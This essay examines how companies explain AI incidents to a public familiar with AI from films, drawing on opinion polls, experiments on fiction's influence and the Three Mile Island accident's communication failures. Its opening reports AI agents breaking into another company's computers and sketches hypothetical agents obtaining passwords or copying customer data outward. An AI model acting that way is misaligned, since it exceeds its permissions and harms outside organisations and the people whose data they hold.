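# Disclosing a real AI incident to a public that knows AI from fiction

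## What is an AI incident, and what do people already expect of one?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does damage, the company that built it usually has to explain the event to the public, sometimes alongside a regulator. The public has known stories about machines that turn on their makers for much longer than it has used AI. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models for other people to download. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If a company in OpenAI's position accurately writes that its agents broke into another firm's computers, many readers will assume that, as in a film, the machine became conscious, wanted to escape and did. If the company instead writes of "unexpected activity during testing", it avoids evoking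 that story but hides the break-in.

### The terms

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions that many governments now start from. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harms that count are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of the laws that protect them, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

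An AI incident can occur even when the system works perfectly, as when someone commits fraud with a voice-cloning program. The definition also leaves out the machine's motives, which a film audience would ask about first.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's term "hazard" covers near misses and also standing conditions. For example, if an agent obtains a working password to another company's network and an engineer stops it before it logs in, that is a near miss. A working password left in a file where an agent might find it is a hazard but not a near miss, because nothing has happened yet.

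An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run by its developer or an outside organisation. Testers often try to provoke bad behaviour, so seeing it during an evaluation may mean only that the test worked. An evaluation becomes an incident when its effects reach someone outside it, as happened at Hugging Face.

Disclosure here means telling the public about an incident, which is different from filing a regulatory report. A regulatory report is a notice to an authority, often confidential, and the law sets when a company must file one. A company can file a prompt and complete report without telling the public, or publish a blog post that satisfies no legal duty.

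### Who needs to know what

People affected by the incident want to know whether it reached their data, money or health, and what they should do today. Everyone else, by far the larger group, can do very little and mainly needs to judge how serious it is by knowing how far the damage went, whether it has stopped, and who controls the system now.

Security staff at other organisations need details that most other readers would find hard to follow. They need to know which route the agents took, which flaw they used and what traces they left, so that they can search their own records for signs of the same activity. Publishing these details creates a conflict for the company, because attackers can use them too, at least until others have repaired the flaw.

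Journalists need times, numbers, a person who will answer questions, and a plain list of what the company does not yet know. Most of the public will learn about the incident only from the headlines journalists write. Legislators want to know when the company learned of the event, whom it told, whether an existing rule applied, and whether the same thing could happen at a competitor.

### Two ways to mislead

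Over-alarm means leading people to believe that an incident was graver than the facts show, and false reassurance means leading them to believe that it was less grave or better understood. Suppose a company's agent copies a customer database to a public server because its instructions told it to "share the results". If the company announces that the agent "tried to smuggle out data", it causes over-alarm, because readers will infer a plan when the cause was a badly written instruction. The company gives false reassurance if it announces that it has "no evidence that anyone viewed the data" but kept no records that could have shown such viewing. The statement would be true, but customers would still conclude that nobody looked.

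Excessive alarm and false reassurance are both errors in what the reader ends up believing, so checking each sentence for accuracy will not catch them. One announcement can make both errors by sensationalizing what the AI did and playing down what happened to the database. The two errors do comparable damage. A customer who is falsely reassured does not change her password, and a legislator who is too alarmed may write a rule against a nonexistent danger while the careless instruction goes unregulated.

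### What Americans believed in autumn 2026

What people already think of AI partly determines how readily they will believe the worst, or disbelieve a reassurance, after an incident. The fullest evidence of these views in the United States is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

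Thirty-eight percent of respondents were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, which gives the 73% in the headline. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked to choose which worried them more, 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents harming humanity, while 12% offered no opinion. Asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies, 45% said they had none at all and 29% "not so much", together 74%, while only 3% had a lot.

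The 52–33 split suggests that more Americans look first for a human culprit than for the machine culprit of the film version. An announcement that focuses on the agents' behaviour and leaves out the staff who set the task and granted the permissions would therefore probably leave the more common worry unanswered. The trust figure is harder to apply. It suggests that a chief executive's word alone will reassure few people, but the pollsters asked about leaders in general, and people who distrust them may still accept a statement that outsiders can check.

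Other pollsters found similar views that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 33%, since a person can fear autonomous agents and still fear people more. More of Quinnipiac's respondents also wanted companies to slow down (47%) than to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety (30%).

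The AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. One respondent, the Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, told the reporters that people relate to the film *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", but his own chief concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. His remarks don't measure public opinion, but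 they show that one person can have both the film and a practical worry in mind, which is roughly how anyone drafting a disclosure should imagine the reader.

In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats rated the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

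### What changed during the year

Earlier polls make it doubtful that the July break-in explains the September figures, at least for general pessimism about AI. Quinnipiac had asked 1,397 adults some of the same questions on 19–23 March, and published the results in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same main title as the September release. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September 53% did, a difference well inside the margin of error. The large change came earlier, with a rise from 44% in April 2025 to the 55% in March. Quinnipiac's polls can't show whether fear for human survival rose over the summer, because the March release reports no question about it. That release does report that 80% were very or somewhat concerned "about AI", but this question was vaguer than the one that produced September's 73%, so the two figures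 aren't comparable.

A panel gives firmer evidence because the same people answer twice. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes 1,241 people who answered in both February–March and June–July. Across the full samples, the share expecting AI to affect the country badly over ten years went from 42% to 39%, not a statistically significant change, while opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The second wave closed on 19 July, too soon to capture much reaction to the break-in, so it serves best as a baseline. Worry was already rising among young adults by then, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey from late June.

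YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Because both groups grew up with much the same films, fiction is unlikely to explain why concern rose only among liberals, though it may help explain why so many people in both groups were already worried in 2023.

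### How much the wording matters

In March, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were concerned about AI. Within two weeks, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to tick all the feelings they had about advances in AI from a list, and 47% ticked "concerned" while 54% ticked "cautious". The lower figure for concern reflects the different question, not a sudden change in opinion. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were, while YouGov let them pick a milder word.

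Answers to questions about extinction vary even more. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that AI *could potentially threaten* survival. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that in March, 41% were concerned that "a technology", with AI not named, *will* cause the end of the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled from 29 May to 3 June called it *likely* that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The polls used different samples on different dates, so the gaps are not purely a matter of phrasing. But "concerned" is ambiguous, since one person may mean that the outcome is probable and another that it would be terrible, however remote. Only 6% of Jain's voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of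 the whole sample thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. A communicator would be wrong to take the 73% as a sign that the country is close to panic.

British answers to similar questions are similar. In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Asked about everyday harm, people gave more ordinary answers. Britain's statistics office, ONS (2026), found in June that the negative effects people named were difficulty telling whether news is fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and a greater chance of cybercrime (63%). An agent that breaks into a company's computers resembles the last two at least as much as it resembles *The Terminator*. Britons are more nervous about AI than average, though. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reported that AI products made 62% of them nervous, against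 an average of 50% across 32 countries.

### What the polls cannot show

The published polls measure what Americans believed about AI but don't separate the possible reasons for those beliefs. By late September, Americans had read about the break-in and about AI executives' own calls for a slowdown, and data centres were an issue in the election campaign then under way. Many people used AI every week, and they had also seen films about AI.

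The obvious proxies don't help much either. Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a bad effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That might mean that experience calms people, or that people who dislike AI avoid it. But greater self-reported knowledge went with more concern. In Quinnipiac's March figures, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Personal background accounted for only 8% of the variation in concern about AI in a statistical model by Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making. The rest would come from temperament, news, experience, fiction and whatever else the model left out.

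These questions also differ from an actual disclosure because they were about AI in general and the distant future. Someone who fears for human survival may be less upset by a notice about a stolen password than someone who has never thought about extinction. To measure how a film affects people's reactions to such a notice, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to watch the film first, then give everyone the same notice.

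## Does science fiction change how people understand news about AI?

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether science fiction changes how people understand news about AI. Researchers have studied how people imagine AI's future, how they talk about it and which policies they favour after being reminded of a film, but in the studies closest to the question, no participant then read about a real incident. The evidence is therefore indirect, and it concerns three different effects that fiction might have.

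Psychologists use the word priming for the effect of earlier exposure on how someone understands new information. Priming by fiction could take three forms. Fiction might make some outcomes easier to imagine. A reader who learns that an AI agent copied files to an outside computer may find it easier to picture an escape, which she has seen in films, than a badly written instruction. Fiction might also supply a shorthand. Calling an incident "Skynet", after the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, conveys a whole plot in one word, even if the speaker doesn't believe it. Finally, fiction might change what people believe is likely or which policies they support.

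If readers only have a vivid picture in mind, a company explaining an incident may be able to replace it with a few concrete facts about what the agent did. But if films have persuaded them that machines like this one turn on their makers, they may take the same facts for a cover-up.

### Imagining a future and expecting it

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied science or engineering. To separate imagination from belief, Vicsek and Pinter asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected.

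More than half of the students said that a bad future was easier to talk about than a good one, and for many the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. They described good futures briefly and kept them close to the present, with better hospitals or a robot that washes the dishes, and few could think of a film to help. But when they discussed what would really happen, most stopped relying on the films. They typically thought that science fiction contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, or that such things might happen in 100 or 200 years. Only six called it entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic.

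These students could picture disaster without expecting it. One said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* came to mind first, but on reflection she decided that the future would not be like that. A half-hour interview gives people time to reflect, but someone who sees a headline about an AI break-in on their phone may stop at the first thought. Vicsek and Pinter did not rush the students, so they could not measure how often that happens.

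How many people think of fiction depends on the question. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted while talking at length about the distant future. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind about AI, and 11% mentioned a fictional portrayal. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers", and 13% mentioned a danger, such as machines taking over, surveillance or lost jobs. The 11% is probably a low estimate, because many people typed only a word or two and, in March 2020, most had seen far more robots in films than in life. Still, it is far below the 50 in 60 among the students, and neither situation matches that of someone reading an incident notice.

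The students' answers also changed between the two rounds of interviews. In 2021–22 many had never used an advanced AI system, and they often drew mainly on films. By 2024–25 they talked more about their own use of ChatGPT and about misinformation and jobs. Some felt that using a chatbot had shown that the films were exaggerated, while others wondered what would follow if a machine could already converse so well. Most experiments on fiction and AI predate this change, so their results may not hold for people who use AI every week.

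### Films as shorthand

About a third of the Budapest students used a film title instead of a description. When asked to describe a bad distant future, one answered only, "Like the Matrix!" People can use this shorthand without having seen the film, since the plots also circulate as jokes and memes. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never watched it.

In *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger warned that counting how often people mention fiction can be a misleading measure of its influence. They analysed 20 focus groups and 45 interviews on new technologies, looking at what speakers were doing when they mentioned a film. According to Vicsek and Pinter, the British participants used fiction mostly as a metaphor or an illustration and seldom as a source of fact. In later work on biotechnology, Kitzinger argued that many people interpret science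 fiction critically, know that it is fiction, and do not necessarily think worse of a technology because a film showed it going wrong.

The Budapest interviews mostly support her, with one reservation. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it unprompted. Hughes and Kitzinger would point out that mentioning it doesn't prove influence. But people are not very good at judging what has shaped their thinking, and much of the evidence for the critical audience is self-reported.

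Mulkay (1991) gives a reason to expect fiction to influence people more than Kitzinger expects. He argues that people who want to know the overall shape of a real story before it is finished must either invent a plot or borrow one. Most people don't know the history of technology well enough to draw precedents from it, so some borrow from well-known fiction such as *Frankenstein*. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, AI experts made the related complaint that popular portrayals distract the public from understanding what the technology can currently do.

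Kitzinger and Mulkay disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different situations. Kitzinger's participants discussed technologies at leisure, with other people present to challenge a silly comparison. Mulkay describes people who have half a story and want the other half, like anyone reading a company's first statement about an incident. A person could easily criticize *The Terminator* in a focus group and still use it to guess what an AI agent was "trying" to do during the six hours that a statement leaves out. If so, the gaps in a statement matter more than the films its readers have seen. This is only an inference from two kinds of evidence that don't overlap, and no one has tested it experimentally.

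The shorthand may also make people take an incident too lightly. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble a film plot. A few of their students reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI. Someone who hears that agents broke into a company's computers and thinks "that's just *Terminator* stuff" is falsely reassured, and fiction has contributed to that reassurance as much as it would have to a panic.

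### Frightening names and pictures

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots", and critics have accused the campaigners of scaring the public. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether this film language changes opinion about the weapons. In her survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva, half answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and half answered one about "killer robots". The difference between the halves was within the margin of error. A majority opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% of respondents were strongly opposed.

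Carpenter concluded that people fear the weapons themselves and not the label. That is reasonable, but the result would look the same if both halves of the sample were already thinking of The Terminator. A question about machines choosing whom to kill may bring the film to mind however the question is worded.

She and her colleague Kevin Young then tried reminding people of the films, as they explained in Good Authority, a site where political scientists summarise their research. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample got the list before the questions about autonomous weapons and half got it afterwards. Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than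 others, but seeing the list first strengthened this opposition only among the most devoted fans. Reading a list of titles is a weaker reminder than watching a film, so the study doesn't rule out that a film seen last week would affect other people too. But it is evidence against the idea that any passing allusion to *The Terminator* will alarm the general public.

Opinion on these weapons can change, however. In Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a researcher replying to Carpenter reports that he varied the context of the question and found that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Political scientists call this framing, the choice of words and emphasis that suggests how to understand something. Unlike a frightening name, his frame gave people a reason to change their minds.

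Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested text and pictures together in the March 2020 survey of 1,936 adults that produced the 11% figure. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both claims and some neither. The researchers also randomly assigned respondents to one of four picture groups. One group saw an Amazon Echo speaker and Apple's Siri logo, one saw two friendly-looking robots, one saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and the film villain Ultron, and one saw no picture. Respondents then rated their support for developing AI, funding it and not banning it, and the researchers averaged these ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

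The pictures of villains had no significant effect on support by themselves. The text had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the optimistic sentence and 2.41 among people who read the pessimistic one, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither group differed reliably from people who read no such sentence, who averaged 2.50. The pictures mattered only in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains next to the warning about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri next to the promise of progress. These two groups differed in both text and picture, so the gap between them overstates the villains' effect. The interaction between picture and text explained about 1% of the variation in support.

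If the same pattern holds for news of an incident, a picture of the Terminator does little harm next to a sober account of a stolen password, and somewhat more next to a paragraph about human extinction. But Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI in general, immediately after a single glance. They did not ask anyone to explain an event, and a reader can badly misunderstand what an AI agent did without changing their opinion of AI.

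### Whole stories

A label or a still picture contains very little story. Researchers who showed people scenes or a whole film found clearer effects, though not on beliefs about AI incidents.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction about tyrannical governments, with roughly a thousand participants. Some people read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, while others saw nothing. All of them then rated from 0 to 100 how justifiable they found various actions against an unjust government. Across the three experiments combined, those who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated both armed rebellion and violent protest at 27, compared with 20 and 21 respectively for those who had seen nothing. In the second experiment, another group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which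 have no tyrant to overthrow. Their answers did not shift significantly, so violence on screen was probably not the cause. The dystopian story did not lower trust in politicians, although many people would have expected it to.

Their third experiment came closest to comparing fiction with a real event. Of 293 students, 94 saw *The Hunger Games*, 99 read and watched real news about the violent protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, and 100 saw nothing. In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris stress that the fiction changed attitudes and the news had little effect. The results in their appendix are weaker than this suggests. Students who saw the fiction rated violent protest and armed rebellion about five points higher than those who saw nothing, but neither difference was statistically significant, even on one-tailed tests, which check for a change only in the predicted direction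 and are easier to pass. They rated violent protest seven points higher than the students who saw the news did, which was significant, and armed rebellion six points higher, which was not.

More importantly for incidents, no student saw both the fiction and the news. Jones and Paris compared one with the other, whereas someone who reads about an AI break-in after years of watching films has seen both. The results are decent evidence that a story can change what people consider justified, at least for a few minutes. Jones and Paris did not test whether a story changes how people read a factual report.

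A film can also make people more comfortable with a machine. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. One was *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his helpful service robot, and the other was a comedy without a robot. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a humanlike robot is. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later. Only the film was randomly assigned, so the later links are correlations, and the sample was small. Even so, the experiment shows why "exposure to science fiction" is too broad a cause to study, since a film's effect on its audience will depend on what its robot does.

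### Why viewing habits can't show that films cause fear

Surveys of viewing habits are cheaper than experiments and much more common. A researcher asks people how often they watch science fiction and what they think of AI, and looks for a relationship. Young and Carpenter's finding that devoted fans are more opposed to autonomous weapons is partly of this kind. The films may have made the fans afraid, but people also choose what they watch, and someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy stories that fit his view. Another factor, such as being young or keeping up with military technology, may lead a person to both the films and the opinion. Worried people may also remember more of the frightening films they have seen, which would produce a relationship even if everyone had seen the same number.

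Young and Carpenter randomized the order of their questions, so their comparison doesn't have this problem. Fans who got the film list first gave more hostile answers than fans who got it second, and the reminder was probably the cause. This shows how a reminder affects fans, but not how they came to hold their views.

Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again six months later to see whether earlier viewing predicted a later change in support for AI. This design makes it less likely that the opinion came before the viewing, though some other difference between viewers and non-viewers could still explain a change. Science fiction viewing on its own predicted no change in either direction. But people who followed technology news almost daily moved about a third of a point further towards supporting AI, on a five-point scale, than people who rarely followed it.

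Viewing was related to support only in combination with other habits, and the direction depended on the habit. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who never watched it. Among fans, predicted support was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends and family and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable, made the menacing films look implausible, and that people talk more about frightening films than reassuring ones. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results. Together, the combinations explained less than one additional percent of the variation in support.

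The fans who read technology news became the most favourable group, which would not be expected if films simply made people afraid. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of research published up to 2025, likewise concludes that the effect is complex and depends heavily on context. The effect is hard to interpret partly because the survey question covers all "science fiction shows and movies", which include both Skynet and the amiable android Data from *Star Trek*.

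### Does talk of extinction crowd out ordinary harms?

Some critics worry that stories in which AI destroys humanity distract people from the harm it already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. If they are right, people thinking about extinction might overlook the details about customer records in an incident notice.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The items were news, not fiction, and ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times*. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe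 by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference just short of significance after correction. The larger experiment that followed found no such drop. With or without the headlines, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

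This is the strongest evidence on the question, because the samples were large and the researchers committed to their hypotheses in advance. It suggests that readers can think about *The Terminator* and still care about the security of their passwords. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because a person can rate both dangers high on a scale, while a front page or a legislative hearing has limited room. The experts who complained about popular AI stories also worried about whether people understand what current systems can do, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated risks without having to explain how any system worked.

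Frightening people about extinction may not get them to act, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they have a stake in which message is adopted, but also a reason to find out which one works. Their conclusion fits the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected.

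### The experiment that is missing

Researchers would need to assign both the films and the notices at random. Participants would watch either a film about AI or an equally tense film without an AI. A day or a week later, half of each audience would read a factual notice about a real AI incident, and the other half would read about a conventional computer failure that did the same damage. The researchers would then ask what had happened, why, how bad it was and whether it was over, and check the answers against the known facts. If the AI film led people to invent motives or exaggerate the damage only when the notice was about AI, it would have changed their understanding. If its audience dismissed real damage as something out of a movie, that would also be an effect, but a question about support for AI would not detect it.

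Existing results suggest that the average effect would be small, but larger among devoted fans or when the notice used language that matched the film. This is a guess, because it assumes that fiction affects how people understand an event in the same way it affects their support for a policy. After reviewing the field in 2026, Vicsek and Pinter still described the effects of these stories on how ordinary people think about the future as under-researched. In 1979, a real nuclear accident happened within two weeks of the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident, but viewers were not randomly assigned to see it, so any difference between them and other people might not have been caused by the film.

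## What happened when a nuclear accident followed a film about one?

*The China Syndrome* opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979, twelve days before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The film's title is an engineers' joke about molten fuel burning through the floor towards China. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near miss at a Californian nuclear plant, and Jack Lemmon plays the shift supervisor whose managers ignore his warnings because acting on them would cost too much. A physicist in the film warns that such an accident could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable.

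### The industry answers the film

Before the film's release, the nuclear industry's trade association sent reviewers letters condemning it. About a week before the accident, the Carolina Power and Light Company rebutted the film in a newsletter, which The Sun's *Truth Is Stranger* reprints. The company told readers that no utility could afford to risk a serious accident, that a worried employee could call the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), collect, and that a real plant's safety would never depend on one system. It also mocked the film's frantic control room, saying that designers had to assume the operators could do nothing for the first ten minutes, so the reactor would have stayed safe without them.

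Events soon contradicted much of this. At Three Mile Island, the automatic systems started as designed, but the operators overrode them. Warnings also had not always reached the people who needed them. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, warned in writing that the same mistake could uncover a reactor's fuel, but the company sent no new instructions to its other customers, including Three Mile Island.

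The newsletter was much better on consequences. It predicted that even a total loss of cooling would cause no deaths or injuries, only a costly clean-up, which is close to what happened. The film's makers had exaggerated what a meltdown would do to the public, but they had a fair idea of how one might begin. Three engineers who had resigned from General Electric in 1976 contributed to the plot, which The Patriot, a newspaper in nearby Harrisburg, described as a mix of real mishaps at American plants since 1970. In the film, the operators think the reactor has too much water when it has too little, because a gauge is stuck. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake, though not because of a stuck gauge.

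### Wednesday and Thursday: "no danger"

Pell (2020), in *Three Mile Island and lessons in crisis communication*, traces the accident to 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March, when several water pumps failed. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should then have closed, but it stayed open. A control-room light showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that it had shut. Cooling water drained out for about two hours. Fearing that the system was too full, the operators also cut back the emergency water supply. By about 7 a.m. much of the core had melted, according to Physics World's *Lessons from Three Mile Island*, but nobody recognised how badly the fuel was damaged.

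The public heard of the accident from a pop music station. Its traffic reporter had picked up radio talk of police and firefighters mobilising, so his news director rang the plant and reached a control room operator, who said he couldn't talk because they had a problem. A spokesman for the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, who was 70 kilometres away in Reading, told the station that a pump had failed, the plant was shut down and there was "no danger to the general public". The station broadcast the news at 8.25. By then the plant had been in a declared emergency for more than an hour.

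At 10.55 Lieutenant Governor William Scranton passed on Metropolitan Edison's assurance that everything was under control. That afternoon he learned that technicians had released radioactive gas into the air to relieve pressure. Jack Herbein, the company vice president in charge, had not mentioned this to reporters because "it didn't come up". At 4.30, within a day of the accident, Scranton's office publicly stopped vouching for the company. It announced that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe" and that the company had given out conflicting information.

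The company held its first press conference on Thursday morning in the nearby town of Hershey. Herbein had no training in public relations. Reporters asked how long the core had been uncovered and what the radiation might do, and he repeatedly answered that the company didn't know. He was right to admit it, but after a day of statements that there was no danger, it made those statements look unfounded. When asked why the plant had released radiation, he said that plants did so every day in normal operation. At another briefing he told reporters, "I don't know why we need to tell you each and every thing", and investigators later concluded that this remark had destroyed his remaining credibility.

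Metropolitan Edison also put out a news release saying the plant was "cooling according to design" while its staff were still struggling to cool it. Peter Sandman, then a young professor covering the story, later asked the company's public relations director how he could justify the phrase. Sandman (2006) recalls in *Tell It Like It Is* that the director said engineers design plants to protect the public even when many things go wrong, so a plant where many things had gone wrong was still cooling according to design. No one could prove the statement false, but it gave more false reassurance than a vague statement would have because it sounded like a measurement.

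Even so, Thursday was fairly calm. The company, the NRC and the governor, Dick Thornburgh, all indicated that the worst was over, and some editors began to wonder whether they had sent too many reporters. The historian J. Samuel Walker used a quotation, "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site", as the title of his chapter on that day in *Three Mile Island* (2004).

### Friday: a false alarm that nobody could correct

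On Friday morning a helicopter crew measured a burst of radiation in the plume above the plant. The reading was high because the crew was right over the vent, but officials mistook it for a reading on the ground, where people lived. Accounts differ on who made the mistake. Sandman blames the head of the state's emergency agency, while the presidential investigators whom Pell cites found that several NRC officials had recommended evacuation because they misinterpreted the burst. Both could be right, since the figure passed through several offices by telephone.

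Metropolitan Edison said, correctly this time, that the radiation did not justify an evacuation. Its staff could also have explained where the reading came from. According to Sandman, Thornburgh didn't ask them because he no longer believed what they told him. He advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

At Three Mile Island, false reassurance helped to cause over-alarm. The two are usually described as opposite risks, as if a company could avoid one by leaning towards the other. But this company had played down the accident for two days, and so it could not correct a later exaggeration.

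The evacuation advice covered a few thousand people, but far more left. Pell gives an estimate of 76,000 within ten miles, while WITF's *Three Mile Island accident was eerily foreshadowed by a Hollywood blockbuster* (2019) puts the number at more than 140,000 across central Pennsylvania. By either figure, most of those who left had not been told to go. Their decision was understandable after three days of contradictory statements, and a parent with a seven-year-old could reasonably doubt that the danger stopped at preschool age.

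### The weekend: the bubble that could not explode

Harold Denton, a senior NRC manager, arrived on Friday afternoon at President Jimmy Carter's request. The White House wanted one person to speak about the reactor and the governor to speak about evacuation. By Saturday, Metropolitan Edison had stopped giving its own briefings. Denton was plain-spoken and worked at the site with a team of engineers, and residents and reporters came to trust him.

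Meanwhile, his colleagues at headquarters were worrying about hydrogen. The overheated metal casing of the fuel had reacted with steam to produce the gas, and some of it had collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. Hydrogen needs oxygen to explode, and NRC staff calculated that radiation was adding oxygen to the bubble by splitting the cooling water, which might make the bubble explosive within days. They had overlooked that in water so full of hydrogen, any oxygen recombines with it almost immediately, so the bubble could not explode.

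This wrong calculation was communicated to the public very badly. Sandman recalls that NRC officials first described the danger to journalists in such technical language that the reporters thought the officials were denying it. Then on Saturday evening the Associated Press reported that the bubble could explode within two days, while Denton, at the site, was saying that there was no immediate danger. On Sunday, engineers established that the fear was groundless. The NRC made no real effort to tell the public about its mistake, and many people went on believing that the plant had come close to blowing up.

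The move to a single spokesman did not produce a single account. The company tried to restrict who could talk, but reporters noted employees' licence plates, found their addresses and called them at home. Many employees talked, though what they knew was patchy and often wrong. The official spokespeople were also short of information because the engineers were too busy to brief them. Sandman thinks that using a single spokesman is a mistake in general. Pell recommends one consistent message delivered by many people, which is closer to Sandman's view than it first appears. Denton probably succeeded more because he could find out what was happening and explain it than because the others had fallen silent.

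The Pennsylvania Department of Health did better than either the company or the NRC. Its officials worried that radioactive iodine might settle on grass and reach people through cows' milk. They warned people not to drink local milk, tested it repeatedly and softened the warning as each test found no iodine. When they declared the milk safe two weeks later, nearly everyone believed them and sales recovered quickly. Sandman, who sells training in risk communication, concludes from this that a first statement should err on the alarming side. The milk case supports that rule only for warnings that people can follow easily, as they could by drinking something else, and that officials can test within days. A mistaken order to evacuate is much more disruptive, and a mistaken warning that nobody can test may never go away, as happened with the bubble.

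### Was the coverage sensational?

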